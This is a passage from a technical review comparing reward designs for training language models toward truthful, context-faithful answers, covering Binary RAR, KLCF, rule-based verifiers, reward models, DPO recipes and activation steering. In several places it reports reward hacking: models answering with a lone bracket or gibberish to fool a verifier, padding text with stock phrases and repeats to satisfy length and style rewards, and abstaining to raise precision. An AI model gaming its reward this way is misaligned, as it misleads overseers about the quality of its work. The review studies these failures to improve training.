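*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) returns to an all-or-nothing reward but makes it more lenient. Its Binary RAR (binary retrieval-augmented reward) gives 1 if a judge finds no contradiction between the whole answer and web pages retrieved for it, and 0 otherwise. It doesn't penalize claims that the pages neither support nor contradict. This would be too lenient for contextual faithfulness, because it would accept the unsupported remark about the Danube's four capitals.

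On requests for biographies, the training reduced Qwen3-8B's claims per answer from 30.0 to 13.6 but its correct claims only from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost all the claims it dropped were wrong. MiMo's answers on FACTS Grounding lost far more supported claims, but the tests differ. Most of Qwen3-8B's claims about people were false before training, whereas 85% of MiMo's claims about supplied documents were already supported, so cutting claims was likely to remove supported ones.

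Binary RAR gives "I don't know" the full reward of 1, so declining never scores lower than answering. Only the penalty for drifting from the starting model discourages the model from always declining. After training, Qwen3-8B declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of questions often about obscure subjects, and the accuracy of the answers it did give rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. In one comparison, a drift penalty weight of 0.001 led to very short, uninformative answers, while a weight of 0.003 prevented this. Wang and colleagues removed the drift penalty altogether, which may have contributed to their models' loss of detail.

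Chen, Asai and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with a VeriScore reward. The share of false claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 40.6%; with Binary RAR, it was 37.5%. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges general helpfulness, the VeriScore model's score fell from 54.7 to 42.2, while the Binary RAR model scored 53.9. They describe no relevance term in their VeriScore reward, so they may have compared Binary RAR with the version of that reward most prone to padding.

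*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) later compared the VeriScore reward with Binary RAR and found little difference. It scored models on a combination of precision and the number of supported claims, so leaving out supported claims lowers the score. Averaged over five tests, Qwen3-8B scored 65.6 before training, 65.2 with the VeriScore reward and 65.8 with Binary RAR. Qwen3-4B got slightly worse with both. Llama 3.1 8B gained more, rising from 61.5 to 68.0 and 68.1 respectively. Models that had learned mainly to abstain scored far lower, between 24 and 44. Luo and colleagues tested these rewards as competitors to their own method, but the results suggest that part of the improvement in precision on Qwen3 came from saying less.

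### KLCF: a checklist of facts worth including

None of these rewards specifies which facts an answer should contain. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with KLCF, developed at the Chinese company Baidu. Before training, the base model answers each question eight times. Software extracts the claims from these answers, checks them against Wikipedia and keeps the important ones that Wikipedia supports. These claims form a checklist of facts that the model can state correctly.

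During training, a judge compares each new answer with the checklist. One reward is the share of all checklist items that the answer covers correctly. Another is the share it gets right, counting only the items it addresses. A small reward model trained on the verified claims estimates whether claims outside the checklist are true. KLCF also uses preference labels, through a general reward model trained on them, which has a low weight.

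Experiments with Qwen2.5 14B show why training needs both the truthfulness reward and the checklist reward. On LongWiki, a test of long answers about Wikipedia topics, the base model's precision was 43.5% and its recall, which measures coverage of expected facts, was 66.1%. Rewarding only truthfulness raised precision to 72.4% but cut recall to 36.9%. Rewarding only the checklist left precision at 42.4% and recall at 67.8%. The preferred mixture of the two reached 55.2% precision and 68.1% recall, preserving coverage at a lower precision than rewarding truthfulness alone.

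Li, Wang and colleagues report that computing the reward took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds for a method that searched for evidence on every claim. Preparing the checklists and the reward model took 20 hours, but both can be reused in several training runs. For contextual faithfulness, software could draw the checklist from the supplied document instead of from the model's memory. An empty or evasive answer would then score poorly for coverage, which Wang and colleagues' claim check doesn't measure.

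### An advertising assistant that checks its links

A rule can still check some parts of a long answer. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Industrial RAG*, trained an assistant that answers advertisers' questions for the Chinese company Tencent. Invented web links were a particular concern because they can cause financial loss and legal trouble.

An LLM judge scores each answer's faithfulness by comparing it with a reference answer, and also scores its style and safety. Software then extracts the links. A link is valid if it appears in the retrieved documents, or if its address begins with an approved prefix and the page responds. Valid links earn a reward and invalid ones incur a penalty. The link check and the safety score count twice as much as the faithfulness and style scores.

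Experts examined answers to 3,000 questions from two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, both using the same ordinary search system. The version after SFT gave unsupported content in 1.17% of cases (about 35 answers), and the version with reinforcement learning in 0.17% (about 5). The experts' ratings for completeness barely changed, from 6.43 to 6.46 out of 10, so there was no sign of the shrinking that Wang and colleagues saw. Comparing answers with a full reference may have discouraged it. The reinforcement-learning model also did better than the original Qwen3-32B on FaithEval's unanswerable questions (53.4% against 44.6%), although its training concerned advertising.

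A two-week live test split traffic evenly between the new assistant and an older system based on DeepSeek-V3. Users liked 0.27% of the new assistant's answers and disliked 0.14%, compared with 0.21% and 0.26% for the older system. The new assistant's rate of invented links was 92.7% lower (0.0003% compared with 0.0041%), but its replies took 3.1 seconds to begin instead of 2.5. Li, Xu and colleagues report that the assistant has run for more than half a year and answered millions of questions.

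These results can't all be attributed to the reward, because the new assistant also had a different base model and a better search system. In a separate live test of the new search system, likes rose by exactly the same amount and dislikes fell to 0.18%. The assistant also has a filter that removes invented links before users see them, so the live figure for links may partly reflect the filter rather than what the model learned.

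## Rule-based rewards and a learned reward model compared on one base model

There are four main arguments for rule-based rewards over a learned reward model. First, nobody has to label preferences, the advantage Si and colleagues stress for CANOE. Second, there is no trained scorer whose errors the model can exploit. Third, a string comparison gives no extra credit for confident or pleasing prose. Fourth, anyone can read a rule and test it before training starts. Most of the early evidence concerns the second argument.

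### Over-optimising a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of optimising a language model too hard against a reward model. Because human labels were too expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the large one.

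The small models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell. Under reinforcement learning it followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the reward model. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the weight of the drift penalty.) The score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. If the formula holds that far, the whole gain is gone at $e$ times that distance, or about 2.7 times. A drift penalty had much the same effect as stopping early.

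Larger reward models and more labels both helped, but the benefit of adding labels diminished sharply. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) varied the number of labelled comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000 and found that the best achievable gain grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$. If the gain were proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, 500 times as many labels would raise it by only about 40%. A curve in $\log M$ fitted almost as well, so the exact shape is uncertain. They picked the best of many existing answers instead of training a model.

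Removing the separate reward model does not prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in DPO and similar methods, and Gao and colleagues' formula fitted the results well. These methods still learn from a limited set of preferences, whereas a rule replaces the preferences.

DeepSeek said it used rules for R1's reasoning tasks partly because of this weakness and partly because retraining a reward model takes additional resources. In the final stage of training, it used preference-based rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model could learn to exploit them if they were used for longer. *DeepSeek-R1* includes a graph in which the helpfulness reward rises while performance on Codeforces programming problems falls. This one example shows that the problem can occur in a large system, but not how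 common it is.

### Changing the prompts and the reward separately

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares a reward model with a rule on the same prompts, which none of the experiments above does. It starts mainly from Qwen3-4B-Base, which has not had the usual training as a chat assistant. It uses three pools of 5,000 prompts: competition mathematics, questions from the web (mostly science and engineering), and open-ended chat, such as a request for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong.

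A verifier is a program or model that checks answers. For mathematics, the verifier is a rule that gives 1 if the final answer is equivalent to the stored one and 0 otherwise. For web questions, it is a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that compares the final answer with the stored one, so only the mathematics runs test a purely rule-based reward. The learned reward model is a public model with 8 billion parameters that scores the whole response without seeing a stored answer.

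Every run uses PPO with the same settings, 60 training iterations and no drift penalty. The two mathematics runs use the same prompts in the same order and differ only in the reward. No run combines chat prompts with a verifier, because chat prompts have no stored answers.

MATH500 and AIME test mathematics, and HumanEval and MBPP test programming. In AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, an LLM judge compares the model's answers with those of a GPT-4 model. The AlpacaEval scores are adjusted for answer length. All figures are percentages.

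| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | MBPP | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 44.1 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, rule | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 61.1 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 57.6 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web, model verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 62.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 56.1 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
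| Web with verifier, chat with reward model | 77.6 | 11.4 | 81.1 | 61.9 | 43.6 | 72.9 |
| Mathematics with rule, chat with reward model | 81.0 | 14.1 | 81.7 | 59.6 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Mathematics and chat, reward model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 56.6 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 56.4 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

### From chat to mathematics

Training on chat prompts with the reward model improved mathematics scores almost as much as training on mathematics prompts with the rule, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. MATH500 rose to 79.2 with chat and 79.8 with the rule, and the rule did slightly better on the harder AIME problems. When Yin and colleagues repeated one of the runs with a different random seed, most scores moved by up to about 2 points, so gaps of that size are weak evidence of a real difference. The reward model did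 more consistently worse on MBPP, where replacing the verifier with it lowered the score by 3.5 points when training on mathematics prompts and 6.1 when training on web prompts.

Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may capture some of what makes an answer correct. Alternatively, this base model may have needed little information from either reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Models from other families gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and one explanation is that the Qwen model's earlier training data included the test problems.

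Yin and colleagues used a different model, Qwen3-4B-Base, but they report no run with random rewards that would rule this out. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the gains in mathematics were much smaller. The MATH500 score started at 43.6 and ended between 42.6 and 47.8 in the four runs. The evidence that a reward model can replace a rule in mathematics therefore comes mainly from Qwen models.

### From mathematics to chat

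Training with the rule on mathematics alone also raised the base model's Arena-Hard score from 26.5 to 64.2, but much of this gain may come from learning to finish answers rather than from getting better at conversation. The base model reached the length limit on 25.6% of the Arena-Hard prompts, compared with 3.2% after this training. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, improved only from 26.0 to 27.2 with the rule. Chat training with the reward model raised its score to 45.9.

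On mathematics prompts, training with the reward model instead of the rule raised chat scores only slightly, by 4.4 points on AlpacaEval and 1.6 on Arena-Hard. On web prompts, training with the reward model instead of the verifier raised them by 12.7 and 7.8 points. Apart from the result, answers to competition problems have less room to differ than answers to web prompts. General-Reasoner-4B, an earlier model trained with the same web verifier on 46 times as many prompts, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval, so more data with a verifier didn't close the gap either.

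The pattern held for Qwen3-8B-Base, which scored 63.6 on AlpacaEval after chat training with the reward model, and 32.5 and 35.6 in the two verifier runs. With Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash as a second judge, the 4B chat model still scored higher than the one trained with the rule, but its lead on Arena-Hard fell from 15.2 points to 7.7. The size of the lead is therefore less certain than which model is ahead.

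Training in two stages combined most of the benefits of both kinds of training. Training on mathematics with the rule-based reward and then on chat with the reward model gave 83.2 on MATH500 and 80.3 on Arena-Hard. The opposite order gave 80.4 and 80.2. On AlpacaEval, the two orders scored 48.8 and 52.2, both below the 61.2 from chat training alone, despite twice as much training.

### How long the answers became

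Models trained with either verifier gave AlpacaEval answers with a median length of 434 to 440 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 668 for the base model. With the reward model, answers grew longer as the prompts became more open-ended: 400 tokens for mathematics, 528 for web questions, 665 for mathematics mixed with chat, and 729 for chat alone.

The shorter answers seem to be due more to the prompts than to the kind of reward, since the reward model led to even shorter answers than the verifiers did when the prompts were mathematics problems. The shortening also depends on the test. On Arena-Hard, the two verifier runs had median answer lengths of 734 and 740 tokens, longer than the base model's 613.

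CANOE's plain GRPO model collapsed into two-word replies, which showed that a rule can also be over-optimised. Neither run here resembles that collapse. Unlike the rule in CANOE's run, the mathematics rule ignores the text before the final answer, so an explanation does not lower the reward.

Some of the reward model's advantage comes from longer responses. AlpacaEval's length adjustment lowers the chat model's score from 68.8 to 61.2, but it lowers the score of the model trained on mathematics with the rule-based reward by only 0.9 points. Most of the advantage remains after such adjustments. On the version of Arena-Hard that adjusts for length and formatting, the chat model still leads 77.0 to 62.8.

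### What the comparison leaves open about faithfulness

Yin and colleagues did not set out to study faithfulness, and none of their tests checks whether a supplied passage supports an answer. The chat model may have become more faithful, or it may have learned to add plausible details that both the reward model and the judge rate highly, and its scores are compatible with either explanation.

A reward model could in principle penalise claims that a passage in the prompt doesn't support. This would be harder with altered passages. If a passage says that Super Mario comes from South Korea, the reward model would have to score "South Korea" above the true answer, despite its own parametric knowledge and preference data that presumably favours true answers. A rule with a stored answer doesn't have this problem. This may be the best argument for rules in CANOE's setting, but testing it would require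 training on the same passages once with each kind of reward.

### What rules get wrong

A rule covers only the property it checks, and it often misses that property in an unfamiliar form. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used rule-based verifiers for mathematics. More than 99% of the answers these verifiers accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86% of correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest set. On general science questions, one verifier accepted just 47% of correct answers. This share also fell as the models being checked became stronger, because the answers to harder problems can take more forms.

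Small choices in a verifier's software greatly affect how many correct answers it accepts. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that rewrote correct answers in mathematically identical forms, such as "0.5" for "1/2". Four configurations of common verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. CANOE uses exact match, which is stricter than any of these configurations.

Language models used as verifiers make different mistakes. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule wrongly rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones. A language model wrongly rejected 16.2% and accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers. To see what such errors do to training, let $\rho^-$ be the chance of rejecting a correct answer and $\rho^+$ the chance of accepting a wrong one. Correct answers then earn $1-\rho^-$ on average and wrong ones earn $\rho^+$, a difference of

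$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so before it divides by the standard deviation, this difference determines how strongly training favours correct answers. The difference is about 0.90 for the rule and 0.50 for the language model.

If the errors are random, a lower $J$ mostly slows learning. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% without errors. Errors that depend on an answer's wording can do far more harm, because the model can learn to trigger them. In one controlled experiment, accuracy fell to 0.6% with a verifier that wrongly rewarded answers containing "python", but was 85.6% with a verifier without this flaw.

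Wrong rejections can also change how a model writes. One model in the survey began answering in Chinese because its verifier rejected answers in English.

### A verifier that accepted a single bracket

Huang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with several verifiers. With a rule alone, its best average over six mathematics tests was 55.0. They then added a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to recheck the answers the rule had rejected. This took 25.7% more training time and raised the average to 57.3, so the rule's wrong rejections had been lowering the model's score.

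Next, they fine-tuned the small language model to be a better verifier. On a fixed set of answers that the rule had not accepted, it recognized 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and wrongly accepted fewer of the others. Yet the model trained with this verifier reached only 55.6. After about 450 iterations, its training reward jumped while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers began to fall. The trained model had learned to reply with a single "{" or a long string of gibberish, both of which the verifier accepted.

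This is direct evidence that a learned scorer can be easier to exploit than a rule, and that accuracy on existing answers doesn't guarantee that a scorer will resist exploitation during training. But other learned verifiers did not fail this way. A 3-billion-parameter verifier that gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning stayed close to GPT-4o's assessment throughout a similar run. These verifiers had a stored answer to compare against, unlike a preference reward model, so the results may not carry over exactly to preference reward models.

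Rules have exploitable gaps too. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic test in which the model was supposed to infer a general rule, but the verifier checked only its predictions for particular cases. On up to 74% of the hard tasks, one model listed those predictions instead of finding the rule.

A program can look for some of these gaps before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes running generated answers through a verifier to find wrong answers it accepts, and comparing its decisions with those of a stricter version. The paper points out that errors may exist even if the generated cases reveal none. Such a test also can't show whether the rule measures the right thing. For example, CANOE's exact match works as written when it rejects a faithful sentence. Huang and colleagues ran similar tests on learned verifiers, so those can also be tested in advance, but a faulty rule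 is usually easier to repair than a neural network.

### LongWriter-Zero: a task without a suitable rule

Some tasks have no single correct answer to check an output against. In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write stories, reports and other texts of up to several thousand words. They call rule-based rewards "generally infeasible" for open-ended writing because its quality is subjective and has many dimensions.

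The main reward comes from a model trained on human-labelled writing preferences. Two further rewards, weighted equally with the first, are closer to rules. One gives full marks if the length falls within a range that another language model has predicted for the request, and the other checks the format and penalises repetition.

On Arena-Write, the team's own test, LongWriter-Zero earned an Elo rating (a score based on wins against other models) of 1,447, compared with 1,343 for DeepSeek-R1. SFT from the same starting model reached only 971. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B, the model on which the writing reward model was built, so the two might share some biases. But LongWriter-Zero also beat six other leading models with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and human annotators preferred it to the two models they compared it with.

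Wu and colleagues report that the model exploited both the learned reward and the length rule. It overused stock openings such as "Early morning..." and inserted sophisticated-sounding words that added nothing, because the writing reward model scored both highly. It also repeated passages with slight changes to reach the required length. Adding rules to a reward model therefore does not by itself prevent exploitation. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that the writing reward does not cover detailed factual accuracy, so a report written from supplied documents would still need a separate check of its claims, such as the LLM judges that Wang and colleagues used.

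### How far the evidence supports the case for rules

Rule-based rewards save less labelling than it first appears, because Yin and colleagues used a public reward model and collected no new preferences. Smaller versions of that model, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, did about as well on Arena-Hard. On the same mathematics prompts, training took 3.0 hours with the reward model and 2.6 with the rule. A learned reward model does require new labels when no existing one measures the desired property, which may well be the case for faithfulness to altered passages.

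Huang and colleagues' experiments support the argument about exploitation, at least for mathematics and some learned verifiers. Yin and colleagues saw no comparable collapse with their reward model, even without a drift penalty, but 60 iterations may be too few for one to develop. The stock phrases in LongWriter-Zero show that a learned reward can favour style over substance. Rules avoid that bias, though exact match is strongly biased towards one wording. Rules are plausibly easier to audit, but none of these experiments tests whether auditing them leads to a better model.

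Rule-based rewards have been argued, but not shown, to work better than a learned reward model for contextual faithfulness. CANOE's results show that a rule-based reward can work, but Si and colleagues did not train the same model on the same passages with a learned reward model.

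## Nine training recipes for following the context compared

CANOE uses reinforcement learning and needs no human preference labels, but DPO can also do without those labels if software writes the pairs of better and worse answers that it trains on. Context-DPO and SCOPE, the two earlier methods that Si and colleagues compare with CANOE, both work this way, and CANOE beats them. Gupta and Gupta later compared GRPO, SFT and DPO from the same starting model and found nearly the opposite, with DPO helping most and GRPO barely helping.

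### Pairs made by machine

Context-DPO builds its pairs from the chains of facts behind ConFiQA. For the question about Bobby Moore, the false chain leads through the United States to Željko Komšić. To write the better answer, software turns each link of this chain into a sentence with a template, such as "[subject] is a citizen of [target]", and adds "So the final answer is Željko Komšić." It writes the worse answer by applying the same templates to the true chain, which leads through the United Kingdom to Charles III. Because the two answers differ in their names but hardly in their style, the model has little to learn from a pair except which source to follow.

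Including the worse answer in training seems to matter a great deal. When Bi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on only the better answers, the share of single-fact ConFiQA questions that it answered from the passage rose from 35.8% to 36.9%. DPO on the pairs raised it to 69.7%. The models seemed to keep most of the knowledge they use without a passage. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, one accuracy score rose from 40.8 to 41.4 for Llama 3 8B and fell from 54.7 to 52.7 for Mistral 7B.

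SCOPE is meant for longer outputs, such as a summary or a description of a table. Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE*, give the example of a medical record that lists "antibiotics" as the treatment. A model that writes "amoxicillin" has made a plausible guess that the record doesn't support. To produce such errors on purpose, they take a set of inputs with reference outputs and fine-tune a model on half of it. For each input $c$ in the other half, the fine-tuned model and the original model then write a bad output together, one token at a time:

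$$y_t^- \sim \begin{cases} p_{\text{tuned}}(\cdot \mid y_{<t}^-, c) & \text{with probability } 1-\alpha \\ p_{\text{original}}(\cdot \mid y_{<t}^-) & \text{with probability } \alpha \end{cases}$$

Here $y_t^-$ is the next token and $y_{<t}^-$ is the text so far. The original model does not receive the input, so it adds whatever usually comes next, and the resulting text is fluent but partly invented. DPO then trains the fine-tuned model to prefer the reference output over this text.

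The best values of $\alpha$ were between 0.4 and 0.6. With less noise, the bad outputs were so similar to the good ones that training lowered the probability of both, and the model began to repeat itself. The model learned little from bad outputs with more noise because they were so easy to recognise.

On news summaries from XSum, SCOPE raised Llama 2 7B's score from 56.3 with ordinary SFT to 65.1 on AlignScore, a trained network that measures how well the source supports the summary. Word overlap with the reference summaries fell from 34.9 to 27.6. Duong and colleagues suggest that the overlap fell because the model wrote less like the SFT model, not because it wrote worse. In a small human evaluation on a different task, covering 125 table descriptions, annotators found SCOPE's version more faithful in 40.0% of cases and the SFT version in 15.2%.

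SCOPE doesn't need preference labels, but it still depends on human-written text because its preferred answers are the reference outputs of existing datasets. Context-DPO needs only a database and templates, but its answers all look alike.

In a third approach, the model generates its own training data over several rounds. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *REFO*, observed that as a model became more faithful, its attention (the weights that set how much each input word contributes) matched the supplied text more closely. They added a training term that directly encourages this match, and report the best faithfulness so far on several question-answering datasets.

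### Nine recipes from one starting model

Gupta and Gupta trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B in nine ways. They tested each version on the 1,089 CounterFact items that the model had answered correctly before this training. The supplied "passage" in this test is a single false sentence, and the model must then complete the same sentence from its opening words. For example, the prompt about the Danube would be "The Danube flows into the Adriatic. The Danube flows into". The update rate is the share of replies that give the false answer, among those that give either the true or the false answer.

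| Recipe | Update rate | Change | Mean change over four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.558 | | |
| GRPO, rewarded for the right answer | 0.569 | +0.011 | +0.006 |
| GRPO, same reward, prompt stresses evidence | 0.595 | +0.036 | +0.017 |
| GRPO, added reward for citations | 0.563 | +0.004 | one run |
| GRPO, added reward for making use of the text | 0.577 | +0.018 | one run |
| GRPO, rewarded for the counterfactual answer | 0.566 | +0.008 | one run |
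| SFT without conflicts | 0.583 | +0.025 | about +0.019 |
| SFT on conflicts, ordinary and irrelevant texts | 0.602 | +0.044 | +0.047 |
| SFT, 78% conflicts | 0.620 | +0.062 | +0.063 |
| DPO on ConFiQA pairs | 0.646 | +0.087 | +0.092 |

The first four GRPO recipes use questions from HotpotQA with true passages. Their main reward is word overlap with the right answer. The reward for using the text measures how much more likely the answer becomes when the model can see the passage.

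The 95% confidence intervals for the effects of the two GRPO recipes with four runs include zero. A further test showed both effects are smaller than 0.044, the amount by which SFT on conflicts beat SFT without them. Gupta and Gupta therefore claim that the effects are small, not that they are absent.

Rewarding right answers did raise word overlap on HotpotQA, from 0.442 to 0.563. A model can evidently get much better at answering from true passages without becoming more likely to follow a false one. The same recipe also left the update rate almost unchanged for Qwen2.5-3B (−0.002 over four runs) and Llama-3.2-3B (+0.002 in one run).

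That is less surprising when the passages are true, because the reward is the same whether the model takes the answer from the passage or from memory. This explanation doesn't apply to the recipe that rewards the counterfactual answer. That recipe trains on conflicts between the text and the model's memory and rewards only answers that follow the text, so it is the most similar of the five to CANOE, but it gained just 0.008.

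The recipes differ in algorithm, data and amount of training, so the ranking doesn't show that DPO is a better algorithm than GRPO. GRPO ran for 200 steps, SFT made two passes over 1,500 examples, and DPO made three passes over 4,500 pairs.

### DPO on familiar and unfamiliar questions

On ConFiQA, the source of its training pairs, DPO raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's update rate from 0.586 to 0.964. It did about as well with four other models from three families. Qwen2.5-7B's rate, for example, rose from 0.446 to 0.969.

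DPO's gain of 0.092 on CounterFact is about a quarter of its gain on ConFiQA. On FaithEval's multiple-choice questions, it raised the rate from 0.684 to 0.716, slightly above the 0.705 from SFT on conflicts. Much of DPO's success is therefore specific to questions like the ones it trained on. It also made two models worse on HotpotQA, where word overlap fell by 0.030 for Qwen2.5-3B and by 0.095 for Llama-3.2-3B but stayed the same for the smallest Qwen.

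### Groups without a signal

Gupta and Gupta found that all the answers in a group earned the same reward on 61.3% of the training items, which gave GRPO no training signal. The same was true of 6.0% of the evaluation items. The model gave the context's answer in at least one of eight attempts on only 38.0% of the training items, so most of the groups with identical rewards presumably contained only wrong answers.

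They tried to fix this with a warm start, a short round of SFT on 200 examples before GRPO. The share of items with at least one success rose to 45.3%, and the update rate rose by 0.023. But about 62% of the items still gave no signal. If both figures describe the same items, some groups must have gone from all wrong to all right, which also gives no signal. GRPO after the warm start added only 0.001.

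Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied the same difficulty in a puzzle world where they controlled what the models had learned beforehand. They trained tiny language models on games in which a key usually opens a chest. Occasionally the lock has changed and only a hammer works, so after the key fails twice, switching to the hammer is more likely to succeed. When the original training data made the switch in 1 of 23 such decisions, 9 of 10 GRPO runs with groups of 4 learned to make it. None of 90 runs learned it when the share was 1 in 232 or lower, and training made switching even rarer.

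The best predictor of whether a run learned the switch was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won. With about 35 such groups, a run had even odds of learning it. When training ran four to eight times longer on a switch that no run had learned before, 15 of 20 runs learned it. This suggests that GRPO can teach a rare behaviour but may need much more training to do so.

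This count may also explain why the warm start failed. Over a third of the training items gave a signal, but the useful groups are those in which following the text succeeds where memory fails. True passages rarely produce such groups, so more right answers on them add few useful ones. This can't explain the result of the recipe that rewarded the counterfactual answer, unless its model almost never gave that answer in training.

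### A direction that was there before training

Gupta and Gupta also looked inside the models. As a language model processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. They averaged the untrained model's activations at layer 21 of 28 over the cases where it followed the text, and again over those where it followed its memory. The difference is a direction:

$$d = \bar{h}_{\text{text}} - \bar{h}_{\text{memory}}$$

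Adding a multiple of $d$ to the activations while the model writes should push the model towards the text, and subtracting it should push the model towards its memory. The test used ConFiQA questions whose true answers the models knew, with random directions of equal strength as a control. The figures are the percentage of these questions to which a model gave only the passage's answer.

| Model | Change to activations | Random direction | Estimated direction |
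|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | added | 46.0 | 56.9 |
| DPO | subtracted | 70.1 | 42.5 |
| SFT, 78% conflicts | subtracted | 67.2 | 26.7 |

Subtracting a direction measured before any of this training can thus undo much of the gains from DPO and SFT. Part of the drop is probably general disruption, since the DPO model gave no clear answer 41% of the time when this direction was subtracted and 27% of the time when the random one was.

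Adding the direction to the untrained model also reproduces some of DPO's effect. On the same 137 questions, the untrained model followed the passage 46.7% of the time, the steered model 56.9% and the DPO model 75.9%, so steering recovered 35% of DPO's gain. Stronger steering recovered 40% but changed the model's other predictions more than Gupta and Gupta allowed. Steering did about as well as a good prompt, which presented the passage as the opinion of somebody called Bob and reached 55.5%.

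They also switched off each of the model's 336 attention heads (the components that carry information from one word to another), one at a time, and listed the eight that mattered most for choosing the text over memory. In each trained model they examined this way, at least seven of the top eight were the same as before training. None of these heads were among the top eight for a task that only required recall. During DPO, the update rate on ConFiQA reached 0.932 after a fifth of the steps, while the direction, which they measured again at each checkpoint, barely changed.

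Training therefore seems to strengthen a tendency that the model already had. The evidence is good but incomplete, because steering leaves about two thirds of DPO's gain unexplained and a stable direction doesn't rule out new computation elsewhere in the network. The starting model had also been through instruction tuning before any of the nine recipes, and that may have created the tendency.

### Which texts a model learns to follow

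Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026), in *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, studied that earlier tuning. They followed three Llama and OLMo models through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, and a fourth, Llama-3.2-1B, through SFT and DPO only. At each stage they measured which traits of a text predicted whether the model would use it. During SFT, all four models came to favour texts that were short, fluent and similar in wording to the question. (The abstract says the models favoured long texts, but the results show the opposite.) In the one model they tracked step by step, accuracy didn't improve along with these preferences. They conclude that the models learn a shortcut, using a text when it is easy to understand instead of judging whether it is relevant.

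DPO returned the preferences in Llama-3.2-1B to about their level before SFT. In Llama-3.1-8B, which had different preference data, it strengthened the preference for wording similar to the question. Wangsajaya and colleagues attribute this to the preference pairs, since the better answers in the larger model's data resembled the question noticeably more than the worse ones did. The rule-based stage mostly moved the preferences further in the same direction as DPO, though Wangsajaya and colleagues compared only the models before and after that stage. The link between the pairs and the models' preferences was less consistent on a fact-checking task.

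If this applies to faithfulness training, Context-DPO's uniform templates are an advantage, because its better and worse answers differ in little besides faithfulness. It also suggests a weakness of CounterFact as a test. Each context is one short sentence that repeats the question's wording, which is about the easiest text to follow, so a recipe that teaches a model to use longer and harder passages may have little effect on the score.

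### Where the audit and CANOE disagree

Si and colleagues retrained Llama 3 8B with the released code for Context-DPO and SCOPE, using XSum summaries for SCOPE. The first five rows show accuracy and the next three show the share of fully supported answers, all in percent.

| Test | Untrained | Context-DPO | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA (altered passages) | 58.2 | 72.9 | 64.6 |
| CNQ (altered) | 45.2 | 62.3 | 60.6 |
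| FaithEval (altered) | 52.0 | 37.5 | 55.7 |
| FiQA (true) | 59.3 | 59.5 | 68.7 |
| Four search-based sets | 44.8 | 43.8 | 46.2 |
| XSum | 64.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| WikiLarge | 77.1 | 78.2 | 80.3 |
| CLAPNQ | 58.5 | 59.1 | 59.8 |
| Average | 57.4 | 59.8 | 63.3 |

CANOE averages 73.6 and has the highest score in every row, even on XSum, which SCOPE was trained on and CANOE wasn't. So the two papers' results conflict on both reinforcement learning and DPO, which lowers the FaithEval score here but raises it in the audit.

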